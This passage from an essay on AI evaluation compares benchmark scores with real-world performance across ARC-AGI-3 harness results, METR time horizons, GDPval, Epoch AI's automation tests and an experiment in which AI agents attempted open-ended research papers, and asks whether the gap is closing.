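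In eight of the ten models, performance had little or no relation, or even an inverse one, to how hard people found each version of the tests. A model that passed a version people find hard might still fail an easy one. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest models, had a pattern much like people's, so this difference may shrink as models improve.

The models' overall scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on eleven ordinary benchmarks. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97, so the connection is very probably real. But scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the same average. That figure is just as uncertain, and a moderate correlation is still possible, but it would have been unwise to rely on the average when choosing a model to read diagrams.

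### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, is harder to pass by remembering answers. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, guess the goal and work out the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model on the same set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. With the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote for itself. The other harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long conversations. With the standard harness, Astra scored higher when asked to reason more, and its best result came at the highest setting. But with the second harness, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none". Astra's score therefore depended more on how the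 software preserved its earlier work than on how much new reasoning Astra did.

Which score to use depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to pass under those conditions. For a comparison with people, the second harness seems fairer in at least one respect, because a person playing a game remembers what she was thinking a minute ago. A company deciding whether to use Astra would also want to know how it performs with its normal software.

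ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and counted how many moves they needed. With the second harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Each median includes only people who finished the level, so people who gave up didn't make Astra look better. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to need more moves than people even when the models won. The result is good evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar system quickly, and it weakens the view that high scores come only from memorised material.

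Astra's result doesn't show that it can do the same outside a game. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. The participants were ordinary members of the public, so the result compares Astra with the average person rather than with people who do such work for a living.

### Measuring tasks by their length

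METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times people on a large set of tasks, gives the same tasks to models, and works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. Length here means the time a person needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon might take five minutes to do a two-hour task.

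A model's time horizon is much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A programmer who can check the model's work and discard failures may care about the 50% horizon. An office that sends out the work unchecked would need a success rate well above 80%, which would limit it to tasks shorter than three hours.

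The horizon has grown faster than many experts expected. In a survey that began in April 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. METR's May figure for Mythos Preview was already nearly that long, with more than seven months left in the year. Past scores on METR's tasks therefore predicted later ones better than many experts assumed. This doesn't establish that the scores predict performance on ordinary work, because a task that takes a person three hours in METR's tests has a clear end, while three hours of office work may include finding out what a colleague meant.

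### Paid work

OpenAI designed GDPval to be closer to paid work. Transformer reports that people with an average of 14 years' experience in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as using a set of files to produce a spreadsheet or slides. Professionals from the same field then compared a model's work with a person's without knowing which was which.

In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 came first among seven leading models on a set of 220 tasks. Graders judged its work as good as or better than a person's 47.6% of the time, according to Gizmodo. That figure includes ties, so the model's work was judged better less often than that, while the person's was judged better in slightly more than half the comparisons. The model was especially strong on document formatting and slide layout. Clients value these, but they may also have led graders to overlook weaker content, as can happen with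 essay graders.

The human baseline is better than in most benchmarks because experienced professionals did tasks from their own fields. But the task writers had already decided what was needed and supplied the files, which is a large part of the work in many jobs.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work that their organisation, Epoch AI, does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. These tasks require finding background information and using several tools. Epoch AI graded the results by the standards it expects of its staff. In October 2026, the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, while both had nearly full marks on several reasoning benchmarks.

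A score of 65% doesn't show how much of the work the models could do. An invoice could meet nine of ten requirements and still list the wrong account. A flawed draft may still be useful, because an employee may be able to fix it faster than she could write one. The graders were also staff of one research organisation, who aren't typical workers, and they were grading attempts to automate their own jobs.

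Hong and colleagues give three reasons why models do better on benchmarks than on real work. Benchmark designers often choose questions to separate new models from old ones rather than to compare models with people. They also choose tasks that are easy to grade. Finally, developers sometimes train models for the benchmark, much as schools prepare pupils for the SAT.

### Research without an answer key

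New research has no answer key to grade it against. Journals and conferences can review an AI agent's paper, but reviewers are often rushed, and a developer can submit many papers and announce only the ones that get in. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a better method. They gave agents the central questions from two unpublished papers, and researchers who had written the original paper graded each result as they would a conference submission. The agents couldn't find the answers online because the papers were unpublished. The graders knew the question well, having spent months on it themselves.

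Claude Opus 4.8 wrote one paper on controlling the personas that language models adopt and another on detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. It had six days for each, $3,000 to spend on its own reasoning, and rented computers for experiments. The graders gave the first paper 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering very well, as their high coding scores would have suggested. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing computers and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one technical fault for them. The scores were a better guide than the forecasts Kirgis and colleagues collected from eleven of their collaborators before the results were known. Nine of the eleven expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

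High reasoning scores would have been a poor guide to how well the agents did the rest of the work. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to those in the original research, but abandoned the ambitious ones after testing them on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after 5. The other tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded its paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

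The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders later found. But the reviews mixed serious faults with trivial ones, and the agents treated them as equally important. When a reviewer attacked the basis of an experiment, the agents added caveats to the paper instead of designing a better experiment. When the most lenient reviewer recommended acceptance, both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

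The papers were also badly written, even after the researchers had asked for a more readable version. David Africa, the other grader, called the prose of the first "dense and heavily hedged", and Nguyen said he couldn't quickly tell what was important in the second. The agents' writing and research may have been bad for the same reason, since an author who can't tell which criticism is fatal will have trouble telling readers which result matters. Orwell had this kind of connection between muddled thought and prose in mind, and readers of these papers who inferred poor thinking from the poor writing would have been right.

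The study has limits. It covers two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also already chosen methods of their own. No human baseline was run under the same constraints. The original researchers had months, and perhaps few people in their field could produce a publishable paper in six days. But a shortage of time can't explain why the agents left most of their money unspent and stopped exploring so early. Repeating one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures.

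### Whether the gap is closing

Developers have released stronger models since that experiment. After examining Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks in 2026, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR warned that the estimate relied on tasks that are easy to verify, and so could exaggerate the improvement. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

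Anthropic's employees rated the models' effect on their own work more highly. In informal polls, they estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. For example, a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still wait a week for an experiment to finish.

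The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. From June to October 2026, he says, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than it would have if it had followed METR's trend.

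Naam's data have the advantage of coming from real work, but they cover a short period. Staff also choose which tasks to hand over, so if they give a better model messier tasks, its success rate can stay the same while it becomes more useful. And he compares real work with a forecast, so a widening gap could mean that benchmarks are a poor guide or that the forecast was too optimistic.

The gap could also appear to close when it hasn't. A model that scores 98% on a benchmark can gain only two points, while one that scores 65% on Epoch AI's tasks can gain 35. To measure the gap properly, researchers would have to give each new model the same kinds of real task, have people do them under the same conditions, and keep replacing benchmarks with harder ones. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with newer models and more papers, but without a matched group of people.

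METR has started to test judgment directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2026 update to METR's evaluations that added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, even though the models were improving exponentially at some other tasks.

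In another study, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophers disagree about which arguments are good, so some of the gap may reflect differences of opinion. But judging arguments is closer than solving mathematics problems to the thinking people hope goes into an essay. Such a model could still write a fluent defence of free buses, but it would be less likely than a person to notice if the defence didn't work.
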